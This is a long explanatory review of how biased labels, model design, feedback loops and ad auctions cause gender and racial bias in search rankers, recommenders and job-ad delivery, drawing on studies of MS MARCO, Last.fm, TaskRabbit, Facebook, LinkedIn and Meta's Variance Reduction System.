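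These results come from sorting items by their biased scores. Vardasbi and colleagues also trained neural rankers on the biased web search labels and tested them on new queries against the true grades. Overall ranking quality, measured by NDCG, fell on Yahoo from 0.649 with unbiased labels to 0.615 with a β of 0.8 and 0.580 with a β of 0.6. On MSLR, it fell from 0.320 to 0.283 and 0.265 at the same β values. The undervalued group's relevant pages moved down, and the other group's moved up.

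A real site wouldn't see these losses, because it has no true grades to test against.

The match between β and lost exposure in the table doesn't carry over to trained rankers. On Yahoo, the ratio of their exposure targets was only 0.48 even with unbiased labels, presumably because a trained model's estimates are imperfect, and it fell to 0.32 with a β of 0.8. On MSLR, it hardly changed from its initial 0.68. More severe bias made almost no further difference on either dataset.

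### Books by women and books by Americans

A ranker can pass on a social pattern without any information about the items. Collaborative filtering, a common method for recommending books and films, uses only the record of who read or bought what. It finds people with similar histories, or items that the same people chose. In *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, Ekstrand and Kluver (2018) tested whether collaborative filtering passes on readers' tendencies to choose books by men or by women.

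One study combined reading records from Amazon, BookCrossing and GoodReads with library data on authors' gender. Of the books in the Library of Congress whose author's gender was known, women had written 22.7%. On Amazon, women had written 30.6% of the rated books, and their books received 38.9% of the ratings. On GoodReads, women had written 37.7% of the books, and their books received 48.2% of the interactions.

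Readers' labels leaned less towards men than the library catalogue did. Ekstrand and Kluver don't say what share of women authors would be fair, because they can't tell whether women are underrepresented relative to some true value. They could identify the author's gender for only about 35% of the books on GoodReads, and the library records didn't represent non-binary authors.

For each source of data, several standard algorithms recommended 50 books to each of 1,000 users. On average, women had written between 40% and 46% of the books a user had read, but this share varied a great deal between users. Several of the algorithms reproduced much of this variation, recommending more books by women to users who had read more of them. The algorithms never used the authors' names, so deleting the names would not have changed the recommendations.

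How closely recommendations follow a user's own pattern depends on the algorithm. In one test on BookCrossing, an algorithm filled all 50,000 recommendation slots with only 69 different books, so nearly everyone got the mix of authors in those books, regardless of what they had read before.

Ekstrand and Kluver also found that requiring an equal balance of men and women in the recommendations reduced accuracy only slightly. This fits the results on MovieLens, where many different lists were about equally good.

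A group can lose exposure because it has fewer labels, even when no reader is prejudiced. In *Bias in book recommendation*, Daniil (2026) used the BookCrossing data to show that collaborative filtering recommends American authors too often. American books dominate the data, and the algorithms favour books that are already popular.

Daniil then examined Booklens, which recommends related books to users of Denmark's public libraries. It also strongly favoured popular books and underrepresented authors from less popular nationalities. Changing the settings reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Daniil warns against generalising from such studies, because the size of popularity bias depends heavily on the data, the algorithm and how researchers measure it.

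### Labels or pretraining?

Developers usually train text rankers in two stages. They first pretrain a language model on a large body of general text, then train it on relevance labels. A stereotype in the final ranking could come from either stage or from the documents being ranked.

*Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?* (Rekabsaz and Schedl, 2020) compared several rankers on MS MARCO, a collection of Bing queries and web passages. The baseline was BM25, an older formula that scores a passage by how often it contains the query's words. BM25 doesn't learn from relevance labels, so any gender imbalance in its results comes from the queries and passages.

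To measure the imbalance, they made a list of 32 female words, such as "she" and "woman", and 32 male ones. In its simplest form, their Rank Bias metric is the share of top results that contain a male word minus the share that contain a female one. If four of the top ten passages contain a male word and three contain a female word, the score is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. Average Rank Bias averages this score over the top one, top two, top three and so on, which gives more weight to the first results.

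On 1,765 queries that people had judged to have nothing to do with gender, BM25's top ten results had a Rank Bias of 0.039 towards men. Two rankers based on BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, had 0.056 and 0.052, and were also much better at finding the right passage. Across all versions of the metric, the neural rankers leaned more towards men than BM25 in 92 of 96 comparisons.

The researchers picked these queries from those whose results leaned most towards one gender, so the scores exaggerate the imbalance in ordinary searches. The 96 comparisons also come from only six neural rankers, each measured in 16 ways.

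To isolate the effect of pretraining, Rekabsaz and Schedl trained four older kinds of neural ranker twice on the same labels. One version started with random numbers for each word, and the other started with GloVe, a set of word representations already trained on general text. Pretraining increased the bias or left it unchanged in 53 of 64 comparisons.

Individual rankers differed, however. MatchPyramid had a Rank Bias of 0.040 without pretraining, about the same as BM25, and 0.047 with it, so the labels added almost no bias and pretraining added a little. PACRR had 0.045 without pretraining and 0.043 with it, so its whole increase over BM25 came from the labels or the way it learned from them.

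A different metric reverses the comparison with BM25. Rekabsaz and colleagues gave each passage a neutrality score, which is 1 if the passage mentions neither gender or both equally, and 0 if it mentions only one. A passage with a single gendered word still counted as neutral. They averaged the scores, giving more weight to higher positions, and scaled the result so that the best possible score is 1. On 215 queries for which they considered gender bias harmful, BM25 scored 0.79 and two small BERT rankers scored 0.85.

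Both findings can be true. Suppose one ranker returns three passages about men, three about women and four neutral ones, and another returns two about men and eight neutral ones. The first has a Rank Bias of 0 and the second has a Rank Bias of 0.2, even though the second returns twice as many neutral passages. Whether neural rankers are "more biased" depends on whether the harm comes from seeing more passages about men than about women or from seeing one-sided passages at all.

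Shuffling the top 200 passages at random would have given a neutrality score of 0.95, higher than any ranker's. Even BM25, which uses no labels, therefore moved one-sided passages up. Rekabsaz and colleagues also moved the passages that people had labelled relevant to the top of each list. This raised the neutrality of the ordinary rankers' results by 0.006 to 0.024, but slightly lowered it on another set of 30 queries. They found no consistent pattern, so the labels don't seem to favour one-sided passages in any simple way.

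### Changing only the labels

Changing the labels and keeping everything else the same is a direct way to find out what they contribute. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues did this in *De-biasing Relevance Judgements for Fair Ranking* (2023), a follow-up to their study of anxious and angry pages in MS MARCO. They used a language model to write a query for each passage, then sorted the queries into female, male and neutral. They paired each gendered query with one about the other gender whose passage was similar in emotional tone and other psychological categories.

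They added these matched pairs to the original training data at a ratio of 25% and trained the same BERT ranker with and without them. Average Rank Bias fell by 17% on the 1,765 neutral queries, from 0.059 to 0.049, and by 35% on the 215 queries from the neutrality study. The differences in tone between results for female and male queries also shrank, by 36% for emotional words but only 7% for words about drives such as power and achievement.

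The researchers measured accuracy with mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 point if the first relevant result is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. The average fell slightly, from 0.308 to 0.300, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. At a ratio of 35%, the loss became significant.

Both rankers started from the same pretrained model, so this is good evidence that training labels affect gender bias in rankings. The matching may not have caused the difference, though, because the added queries were also artificial and all about men or women, and the researchers didn't train a ranker on similar queries without matching them. Labels may also cause more than 17% of the bias, because the original labels were still in the training data.

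The examples that a ranker learns to reject also affect its bias. Engineers usually pick these at random from passages that match the query's words but aren't labeled relevant. In *A Light-weight Strategy for Restraining Gender Biases in Neural Rankers* (2022), Arabzadeh, Bagheri and colleagues chose many of them from the most gendered passages instead. The ranker learned to rank such passages lower, and the gender bias of its results fell. For the query "is a supervisor considered a manager?", a passage that describes a manager as "a person who manages men" fell from the top three to 22nd place.

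Accuracy again changed little. Mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.369 to 0.358 for BERT and rose slightly for another model, Electra. But this method teaches the ranker to treat gendered language as a sign of irrelevance, which could lower the rank of a passage that answers the question well but contains the word "he".

Labels can also affect how well a search engine serves people who ask about women. In *Addressing Gender-related Performance Disparities in Neural Rankers*, Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2022) tested 1,405 queries about men and 1,405 about women. Two neural rankers scored 14% and 20% higher on the queries about men. The researchers attribute this to queries about men sharing more words with the passages labelled relevant to them, which makes the connection easier to learn.

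BM25, which learned nothing from the labels, also did 22% better on queries about men. The gap must therefore partly reflect differences in how easy the test queries are, rather than training. The neural rankers' gap was smaller than BM25's in relative terms but larger in absolute terms (0.06 to 0.07 points, compared with 0.05).

Seyedsalehi and colleagues then balanced the training data so that queries about men and queries about women shared the same number of words with their relevant passages. The gap shrank significantly, and for one model it nearly disappeared, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. Since the test queries hadn't changed, the original training labels must have caused part of the gap.

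None of these studies trained the same ranker on both original and rebalanced labels, with and without pretraining. That comparison would show how much bias comes from the labels, how much comes from pretraining, and whether the two reinforce each other.

The model's design also affects how biased its rankings are, even with the same relevance labels. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025) describes a ranker trained on the usual MS MARCO labels, with an adjustable weight for controlling gender bias. Lowering the weight reduced the bias with a small loss of accuracy. Rekabsaz and colleagues also reduced bias by training a BERT ranker to keep a second network from detecting whether a text was gendered. One version raised neutrality from 0.85 to 0.90 with no significant loss of accuracy, while the most neutral version reached 0.93 but lowered NDCG from 0.252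 to 0.197.

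## Does the bias grow when the model's rankings shape the next round of labels?

A ranker's lists affect the clicks that engineers use to train its next version. If users undervalue a group, its members get fewer clicks, so the ranker lowers their scores and moves them down the list. Fewer people then see them, they get even fewer clicks, and the next version ranks them lower still. This feedback loop repeats the "double penalty" with each retraining. Whether the gap keeps growing depends on how the site orders its results and which clicks it trains on.

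### One man, one woman, four rounds

Suppose the same man and woman, who are equally good, appear together in 1,000 searches per round. Recruiters look at the upper candidate in 90% of searches and the lower one in 30%. When they look at the man, they click on him 50% of the time. Their β for women is 0.8, so when they look at the woman, they click on her 40% of the time.

In round 1, the site has no data and shuffles the order. Recruiters look at each candidate 600 times, which gives the man 300 clicks and the woman 240. Engineers train the ranker on these clicks, and it always puts the man first. In round 2, he gets 450 clicks and she gets 120. Her clicks have fallen from 80% of his to 27%, although the recruiters are no more prejudiced than before.

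Round 3 is the same as round 2 because she is already last in a list of two. The table shows her score as a percentage of his under this and other policies.

| Order of results | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score first | Latest clicks | 80 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Higher score first | All clicks so far | 80 | 48 | 40 | 36 | 27 |
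| Drawn by lot, with odds set by the scores | Latest clicks | 80 | 72 | 68 | 66 | 64 |
| Higher score first, but 20% of searches shuffled | Latest clicks | 80 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Higher score first, but 20% of searches shuffled | Latest clicks from shuffled searches | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Higher score first | Latest clicks, corrected for position | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

In every row the gap either stays the same or grows and then levels off. It levels off because some recruiters always look at the lower candidate. If nobody did, the lottery in the third row would multiply her relative score by 0.8 each round, giving 80, 64, 51, 41 and so on toward zero.

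Correcting for position bias, or training only on shuffled searches, stops the loop from adding to the bias but leaves the original 20% discount. If her score had fallen to 27%, either method could bring it back to 80% in one round. Shuffling some searches and then training on all the clicks together helps much less.

Even with the position correction, she stays in second place and gets 120 clicks to his 450, because the ranker always puts the higher score first, however small the gap. The correction does help women who are better than the men above them, because it lets a woman overtake a man if she is just over 25% better. Without it, a woman in second place would have to be 3.75 times as good, which is impossible here because the man's relevance is 0.5.

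Raw clicks would also preserve an early lead if users had no prejudice (β = 1). One of the two would get a few more clicks in round 1 by chance, take the top place, and then get three times as many clicks as the other. Over many such pairs, though, women would win about half the time, whereas with a β of 0.8 the same gender wins nearly every pair.

The recruiters in this example never change, so the loop runs entirely through the data. In practice, a ranking could also change the recruiters by showing them mostly men at the top. If they conclude from this that men are better suited to the job, β itself falls, and correcting for position would not prevent that.

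### Simulated listeners

Researchers have simulated this feedback loop, mostly for music. *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020) found that collaborative filtering passes on the gender bias in listening records, and called for simulations or long-term data. *Break the Loop* (Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, 2021) ran such a simulation using the listening records of about 112,000 users of Last.fm, a site that tracks what people listen to.

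Women made up 25.4% of the artists the algorithm recommended, almost the same as their 25.3% share of the artists in users' listening, but the algorithm ranked them lower than men. In a list of ten, the first woman appeared in about eighth place on average and the first man in about second. With random recommendations, the first woman appeared in about fourth place.

To simulate the feedback loop, the researchers assumed that each user played all ten recommended artists. They added these plays to the records, retrained the algorithm, and repeated this 20 times. The assumption removes much of what drives the loop in the recruiting example, because listeners who play everything don't overlook the bottom of the list or skip the women on it. Ferraro and colleagues plot how the recommendations change over the 20 rounds, but they don't report a figure for any growth in the gender gap.

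One remedy is to move every male artist down a fixed number of places before users see the list. Moving men down seven places raised women's share of the recommendations to almost 2 percentage points above their share of users' original listening, and lowered NDCG by 4.9% on average. Moving men down 20 places raised women's share to more than 6 points above that level and lowered NDCG by 15%. Fewer artists had to be moved in later rounds, because the algorithm learned from the rebalanced plays and began to recommend more women by itself.

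That last result depends on how listeners behave. Simulated users who play whatever they get have a β of 1, so more exposure for women turns fully into more plays. Real listeners might skip some of the new recommendations, and the algorithm would learn from those skips too. In a follow-up, *It's Not You, It's Me*, Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer varied how the simulated users choose and found that the re-ranking strategy affected gender fairness over time more than how users chose. This makes the remedy look more robust, although the users were still simulated.

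A feedback loop can also serve some groups of users worse than others. In a simulation from *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), every algorithm tested drifted further from women's initial preferences than from men's. Women were the minority in the data, so the difference could arise without any prejudice against them.

### Can search results change people's minds?

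Experiments on the feedback loop between search results and users have mostly used image search, where people can see at a glance who is shown doing a job. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, first searched Google Images for "person" in the local languages of 37 countries. Countries with more gender inequality had a larger share of men in the first 100 results, with a correlation of about 0.47. A repeat in 52 countries found a correlation of 0.50. These correlations are consistent with search results reflecting society, but they don't show that users' clicks caused the pattern, because web pages in more unequal countries may simply contain more pictures of men.

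The researchers then tested whether such results influence people. They showed 130 Americans made-up pages of image results for four unfamiliar occupations, such as peruker (a wig maker). Some pages had 90% men, as in the results for "person" in Hungary or Turkey, and others had equal numbers of men and women, as in Iceland or Finland. Afterwards, participants chose a woman as the more likely person to work in the occupation in 31% of answers when the page had shown mostly men, compared with 58% when it had been balanced.

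Participants also chose between a male and a female applicant, seeing only a picture of each. They chose the woman about 39% of the time after the male-dominated pages and 64% after the balanced ones (calculated from the published test statistics). Another experiment, with 128 people, found a similar difference between choices made after pages with 90% men and choices made after pages with 70% women.

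The effects are large for a single page of pictures, and the researchers assigned the pages at random. But participants knew almost nothing about the jobs, had no CVs to read, and had just answered questions about which gender was more typical. They also saw both kinds of page, so some may have guessed the purpose. Experienced recruiters would probably be harder to influence.

Before seeing any pictures, people already assumed that these workers were men. The balanced pages changed that assumption, but the male-dominated pages left it largely unchanged. In a separate experiment with 137 people, male-dominated pages did strengthen it somewhat. Skewed results may therefore do more to maintain a stereotype than to strengthen it.

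*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) measured the gender balance of faces in Google's top 100 images for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" or "neighbour", on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). For the 685 occupations it could match to US census data, the images averaged 0.15 (about 57.5% men) and the workforce averaged 0.08 (about 54% men).

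They then randomly assigned 423 Americans to look up occupations in Google Images, to look them up in Google News, or to search for unrelated things such as apples. Each person rated which gender they associated with 22 occupations, using the same scale. Those who had searched for images rated occupations as 0.06 more gendered than either other group did. If a rating is read as a guess about the workforce, 0.06 equals 3 percentage points. *Representativeness and face-ism* reports that an earlier study of image results by Kay and colleagues found an effect of about 7%.

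A three-point shift is much smaller than the shifts for perukers and probably closer to the effect of an ordinary search. People run many searches, so small effects could add up, or they could fade within hours. Three days later, the image group still had a stronger unconscious association of men with science than the group that had searched for apples, but Guilbeault and colleagues consider their results on unconscious bias only suggestive.

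Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* that online images show women as younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. In their experiment with 459 people, participants who had found and uploaded a picture of a woman in an occupation gave age estimates for that occupation that were, on average, 5.5 years lower than those of participants who had uploaded a picture of a man.

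The 5.5-year figure overstates the effect of the pictures, because participants chose their own. Someone who already thinks of dancers as young women will tend to pick a picture of one. The control group is a fairer comparison. They saw no pictures of occupations but still guessed ages 2.2 years younger for jobs they thought of as female. Searching for images widened that gap by 0.8 years. The evidence on hiring is weaker because it is a correlation across occupations. Control participants gave a higher ideal hiring age for jobs they associated with men.

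These experiments all cover half of the loop, the effect of search results on people's beliefs. None tested whether the changed beliefs would lead people to click differently in a later search, or whether a ranker trained on those clicks would be more biased.

### What happens when the ranking becomes fairer?

Fairer rankings might reduce the bias in the next round of labels. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested one step of this with 1,079 people on Mechanical Turk, who played employers. Each participant saw three lists of candidates, one each for help with moving house, event staffing and shopping. Each list showed ten real TaskRabbit workers, seven men and three women, from whom the participant picked four in order of preference.

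The researchers replaced the workers' names and randomly assigned each participant to a type of ranking. Some saw TaskRabbit's own order, in which most of the women were in the bottom half. Others saw a random order or a "fair" order, which put the women second, fourth and sixth. For some participants, the researchers also swapped every worker's gender, so that three men had the profiles and places of the three women.

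| Job | Women among first choices: TaskRabbit / fair order | Women among all four choices: TaskRabbit / fair order | Men among all four choices: fair order, genders swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% / 27.7% | 23.3% / 28.5% | 30.9% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% / 28.7% | 29.9% / 32.4% | 27.6% |
| Shopping | 20.7% / 27.8% | 28.5% / 32.9% | 28.7% |

The fair order helped women in all three jobs, especially as first choices. A site that trained on those choices would get less skewed labels. The random order produced much of the same gain. Women got 22% to 25% of first choices under it, so a good part of the improvement came from no longer placing women at the bottom.

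Fair ranking didn't remove employers' preferences. With the same profiles in the same places, women got 28.5% of the choices for moving jobs and men got 30.9%. For the other two jobs, men were chosen less often than women. Sühr and colleagues conclude that fair ranking is less effective where employers have a persistent gender preference, as in moving. The averages don't quite support this, since women's share rose most in moving, where it had started lowest. But women still had a smaller share there than in the other jobs.

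The fair order helped most when the women's records were similar to the men's, and less when the men had completed far more tasks. It made little difference when the women had strong records, because participants were already choosing them often.

Participants generally preferred workers with more completed tasks. A woman who misses out on jobs because of her place in the list will have completed fewer tasks the next time someone searches, and neither shuffling nor a position correction would stop that loop.

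The participants weren't hiring anyone, and some tried to be fair. In a sample of 100 of the longer written explanations, about 12% described deliberately balancing men and women. Real employers might do this less. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites user studies in which people often preferred gender-biased recommendations to corrected ones, even when they knew about the bias.

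The experiment also stopped after one round. In the recruiting example, equal exposure gives a woman 80% as many clicks as an equally good man, so a ranker trained on those clicks would put her second again as soon as the site dropped the fair order. In the music simulation, however, the algorithm gradually came to make the correction itself. The results differ because β is 0.8 in the recruiting example and 1 in the music simulation. A temporary correction can last if low exposure was the only problem, but a site whose users are prejudiced would have to keep correcting.

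### The whole loop on a real site

None of these studies follows the whole loop on a live platform, from biased clicks to a retrained ranker to new clicks, for people of different social groups. The film experiment by Agan and colleagues came closest, but it was an online survey and didn't retrain the model on the choices people made from its ranking.

Yan and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who build recommender systems at seven large technology companies, and found that feedback loops were one of the difficulties they faced in making live systems fair. *Breaking the Loop* (2026) uses live tests on the YouTube Music homepage to compare several ways of interrupting feedback loops, but its goal is to help listeners find new music, not to treat groups of artists equally.

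A similar test for gender or race would need two versions of a ranker, one retrained on ordinary clicks and the other on clicks from shuffled lists. Engineers would have to keep the two sets of training data separate so that clicks from one version didn't influence the other. After several retrainings, a growing difference between the versions in a group's exposure would show how much the loop through data adds. To check for the loop through people, engineers could then show both sets of users the same shuffled lists and see whether users of the more biased version had become more biased themselves.

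## What do audits of job adverts and professional networks show?

Researchers have checked live commercial platforms for gender and racial bias by buying adverts and using the platforms' reports of roughly who saw them. This method doesn't require access to click logs or the ability to retrain models, which outsiders lack. An advert audit costs a few thousand dollars, whereas the audit of Facebook's News Feed needed hundreds of people to share their screens.

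The cause of a gap is much harder to establish. If more men than women see a job advert, the platform may have learned from clicks that men are more likely to respond, or it may cost more to show adverts to women.

### How an advert reaches people

The advertiser supplies the text and picture, chooses an audience (all adults in the United States, for example), sets a budget, and picks an objective such as views or clicks. Each time someone in that audience opens the site, the platform runs an auction among the adverts aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, Facebook's owner, uses to pick the winner:

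total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. A ranker makes the same kind of prediction, and learned bias can enter through this prediction.

Suppose an employer bids $2 per click on a job advert with a quality score of 0.01, and the model predicts a 2% chance of a click from a man and 1.5% from a woman. The advert is worth 2 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05 for him and 0.04 for her. If the best rival advert is worth 0.045 for both, the half-percentage-point difference in predicted clicks means only the man sees the job advert.

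The woman can also miss the job advert when the model predicts that she is more likely than the man to click on it. With a predicted click rate of 2.2%, the advert is worth 0.054 when shown to her. If a shop that wants female customers has raised the value of the best competing advert to 0.055, she sees the shop's advert instead. The job advert again reaches only the man, this time because of competition from the shop rather than anyone's clicks on job adverts.

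### Lumberjacks, cashiers and invisible pictures

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, advertised eleven types of job on Facebook. The adverts ran at the same time, targeted the same audience and used the same bidding strategy, so only the text, picture and link differed. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the adverts were 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. All the adverts faced the same competition for the same people, so the price of reaching each group can't explain why some adverts reached different groups than others.

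Facebook reports the gender of an advert's audience but not its race. To estimate it, the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's race. They uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from other parts, then inferred the audience's race from the locations Facebook reported.

Facebook also showed different housing adverts to different audiences. About 73% of the people who saw an advert for luxury rentals were Black, compared with 51% for cheap houses for sale. A generic advert that linked to Google reached an audience similar to that for luxury rentals. The advert for cheap houses was therefore the unusual one, because Facebook showed it to fewer Black users than it would have by default.

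Most of the skew came from the pictures. With no picture or text, the audience was 48% men for a bodybuilding site's advert and 40% men for a cosmetics site's advert. With pictures, the bodybuilding advert's audience was over 75% men and the cosmetics advert's was over 90% women. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women clicked at about the same rates as before.

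Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook was reacting to early clicks by using pictures that were 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but the image data was still in the file. The audience was about 60% men for adverts with hidden "masculine" pictures and about 45% men for those with hidden "feminine" pictures, almost the same as with the visible versions. Users can't have responded differently to identical white squares, so software must have recognised the pictures and predicted who would be interested before anyone saw them.

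Those predictions most likely come from how men and women responded to similar adverts in the past, since Facebook says it scores adverts by the feedback it expects. The researchers showed that the skew didn't start with users' reactions to these particular adverts, which leaves earlier reactions as the best explanation. They couldn't confirm this because they couldn't see the training data.

### More clicks, fewer views

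For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook advert with the text "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and maths), aimed at all adults in 191 countries. Facebook showed it 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, or 28% more often to men.

The average click rate was 0.167% for women and 0.131% for men, so the algorithm probably hadn't learned to show women the ad less because they clicked less. Women also weren't harder to reach, since they use Facebook at least as much as men.

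Lambrecht and Tucker then collected the bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers. These averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. For women aged 25 to 44, who had the largest shortfall in views, the difference was roughly 10 to 12 cents. The careers site had set the same maximum bid for everyone, so it would have lost more of the auctions for women.

Other advertisers may pay more to show adverts to women because women buy more. In separate data from an online shop, women who clicked on an advert were more likely than men to put something in their basket. If this is the reason, the gap still came from user behaviour, specifically shopping. By outbidding a careers advertiser, a shop can keep a woman from seeing the careers advert even if nobody involved is biased against women in science and no model has learned such a bias.

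The click rates are weaker evidence than they look, because the women who saw the advert weren't a random sample. If Facebook showed it only to the women it predicted were most likely to click, their click rate could be high even if women in general were less interested. A small survey offers some reassurance, as the 75 men and 77 women who looked at the advert said they were about equally likely to click on it.

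Lambrecht and Tucker also checked whether the algorithm had learned local prejudice. The gap between the numbers of men and women the advert reached was no larger in countries where women had less education or employment. This is a rough test, partly because they counted countries with missing data as having low scores. They call their evidence on prices suggestive because they couldn't observe the auctions.

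Repeat campaigns on Google's display network, Twitter and Instagram also got more views from men. On Google's network, women again clicked more than men. Instagram showed the advert 9,595 times to men and 1,560 times to women. Women there clicked less than half as often as men, and each click from a woman cost nearly twice as much, so prices and what the system learned from clicks could both have contributed to the gap.

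Ali and colleagues also found support for the price explanation. When they ran the same advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50, the audience went from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest, apparently because small budgets mostly reach the users who are cheaper to advertise to.

The two studies are compatible because prices can skew the delivery of every advert towards men, and predictions can then direct the lumber advert to men and the cashier advert to women. An auditor who runs a single advert sees only the combined effect.

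### Same qualifications, different workforces

Facebook could have defended the lumber result by arguing that more men are qualified for lumber work. This argument matters legally as well as scientifically, because US employment law allows preferences based on genuine job requirements.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test to exclude that explanation. They simultaneously advertised two real vacancies requiring the same skills, at employers whose staff had different gender mixes. For example, Domino's and Instacart both wanted delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. Qualifications, competition and time of day affect both adverts equally. If the Instacart advert still reaches relatively more women, the platform has reproduced a difference in the workforce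 unrelated to ability.

The researchers ran three trials of each pair, with a different audience each time. On Facebook, they ran one set of three with the "conversion" objective, which seeks people likely to apply, and another with "reach", which seeks as many viewers as possible. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so the audience lists they uploaded there included only men from half of North Carolina's counties and only women from the other half. The table shows how many of the three trials had a statistically significant gender gap.

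| Job | Share of women at the two employers | Facebook, conversion | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's 2%, Instacart over 50% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia about 14%, Netflix 35% (technical staff) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Car dealers 18%, jewellers 62% (whole industry) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

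Facebook's gaps were smaller under the reach objective but didn't disappear. Asking for likely applicants therefore seems to add to the skew, as one would expect if the model had learned different response rates for men and women. The remaining skew is harder to blame on the advertiser, who asked only for viewers.

The single significant result on LinkedIn was barely over the threshold. With nine tests, the chance of at least one such result is about 37% even if there is no skew at all. (The paper also contradicts itself about the direction of this gap. It calls the direction surprising, but describes it as more women seeing the jeweller's advert, which is what the researchers had predicted.)

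LinkedIn did better than Facebook here, but its test was less sensitive. LinkedIn hides viewers' locations in counties with very few viewers, so the researchers lost 31% to 44% of their data in the trials they list. In one of the driver trials, this left about 450 usable views per advert, which by a rough calculation is enough to reliably detect only gaps of nine percentage points or more. In that trial, the share of women among viewers was about five points higher for the Instacart advert than for the Domino's one, which could be chance or a small real skew.

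The design controls for qualifications but not for interest. If more women than men shop with Instacart, more women may recognise the name and click on its vacancies. Facebook's model would then predict clicks accurately, but its predictions would still repeat the existing division of labour.

### Colleges and a state agency

The same team applied the method to race in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024). They paired ads for for-profit colleges, whose students nationally are 25% Black, with ads for public colleges, whose students are 14% Black. All the colleges offered online degrees and admitted about half or more of their applicants. When the ads used neutral pictures, Meta showed the for-profit college's ad to relatively more Black users in all three pairs, and the gap was statistically significant in two. The skew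 was larger when the ads used pictures from the colleges' own marketing.

For-profit colleges have a history of aiming their marketing at racial minorities, and some leave their graduates with poor job prospects. Black users may have clicked on these adverts more often in the past because advertisers showed the adverts to them more often. A model trained on those clicks would continue the targeting after the advertiser had stopped asking for it. This would be the feedback loop from the previous section, but started by an advertiser's choice rather than a user's prejudice.

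When auditors have to guess people's race or gender, their mistakes mix the groups together and make them look more alike. Heidemann (2024) showed in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* that audits like these can also miss real skew unless auditors adjust for the errors.

A US state agency wanted its Google Search adverts for small-business support to reach equal numbers of men and women. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, found that Google had consistently shown the adverts more to users it had labelled male. They name predicted relevance, competition from other advertisers and different engagement rates as the usual causes of such skew. Because this was a single ordinary campaign with no paired advert for comparison, it can't show how much each cause contributed.

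The agency reduced the skew by splitting its budget between campaigns that used Google's gender labels, while still including users whose gender Google hadn't inferred. An employer can't do the same, because the platforms forbid US advertisers to target job adverts by gender. The rule is meant to stop employers from excluding women, but it also kept Lambrecht and Tucker from correcting the imbalance in their own campaign. When they tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, Facebook rejected the adverts.

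### What authorities have decided

In 2022, Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discriminatory housing adverts. It agreed to keep the mix of people who see a housing advert close to the mix of people eligible to see it. The gap between the two is the share of views that would have to move from one group to another to make them match. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but get 60% of the views, the gap is 10%. Among adverts with at least 1,000 views, Meta has to keep the gender gap below 10% for 91.7% of adverts and the racial gap below 10% for 81%.

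To do this, Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which checks who is seeing an advert while it runs and raises or lowers the bids for particular users. The system changes the bid that the model's learned predictions are multiplied by, rather than retraining the model on different labels.

In their 2025 audit, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, with Meta's system switched on for one advert in each pair. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the gap was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it. But adverts with the system reached 10% fewer people on average, and each person cost 12% more to reach. In several trials with a hair-product advert, both groups saw less of it, so Meta had narrowed the gap partly by showing the advert to fewer people.

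The settlement's terms count views rather than viewers, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would pass as perfectly equal.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, where it seems to do much less. Black users made up 60% to 65% of the hair-product advert's audience without the system, 43% to 44% when the researchers declared the advert as housing, and 55% to 60% when they declared it as employment or credit. This was only one advert, but the result suggests that Meta applies a looser standard where no settlement binds it.

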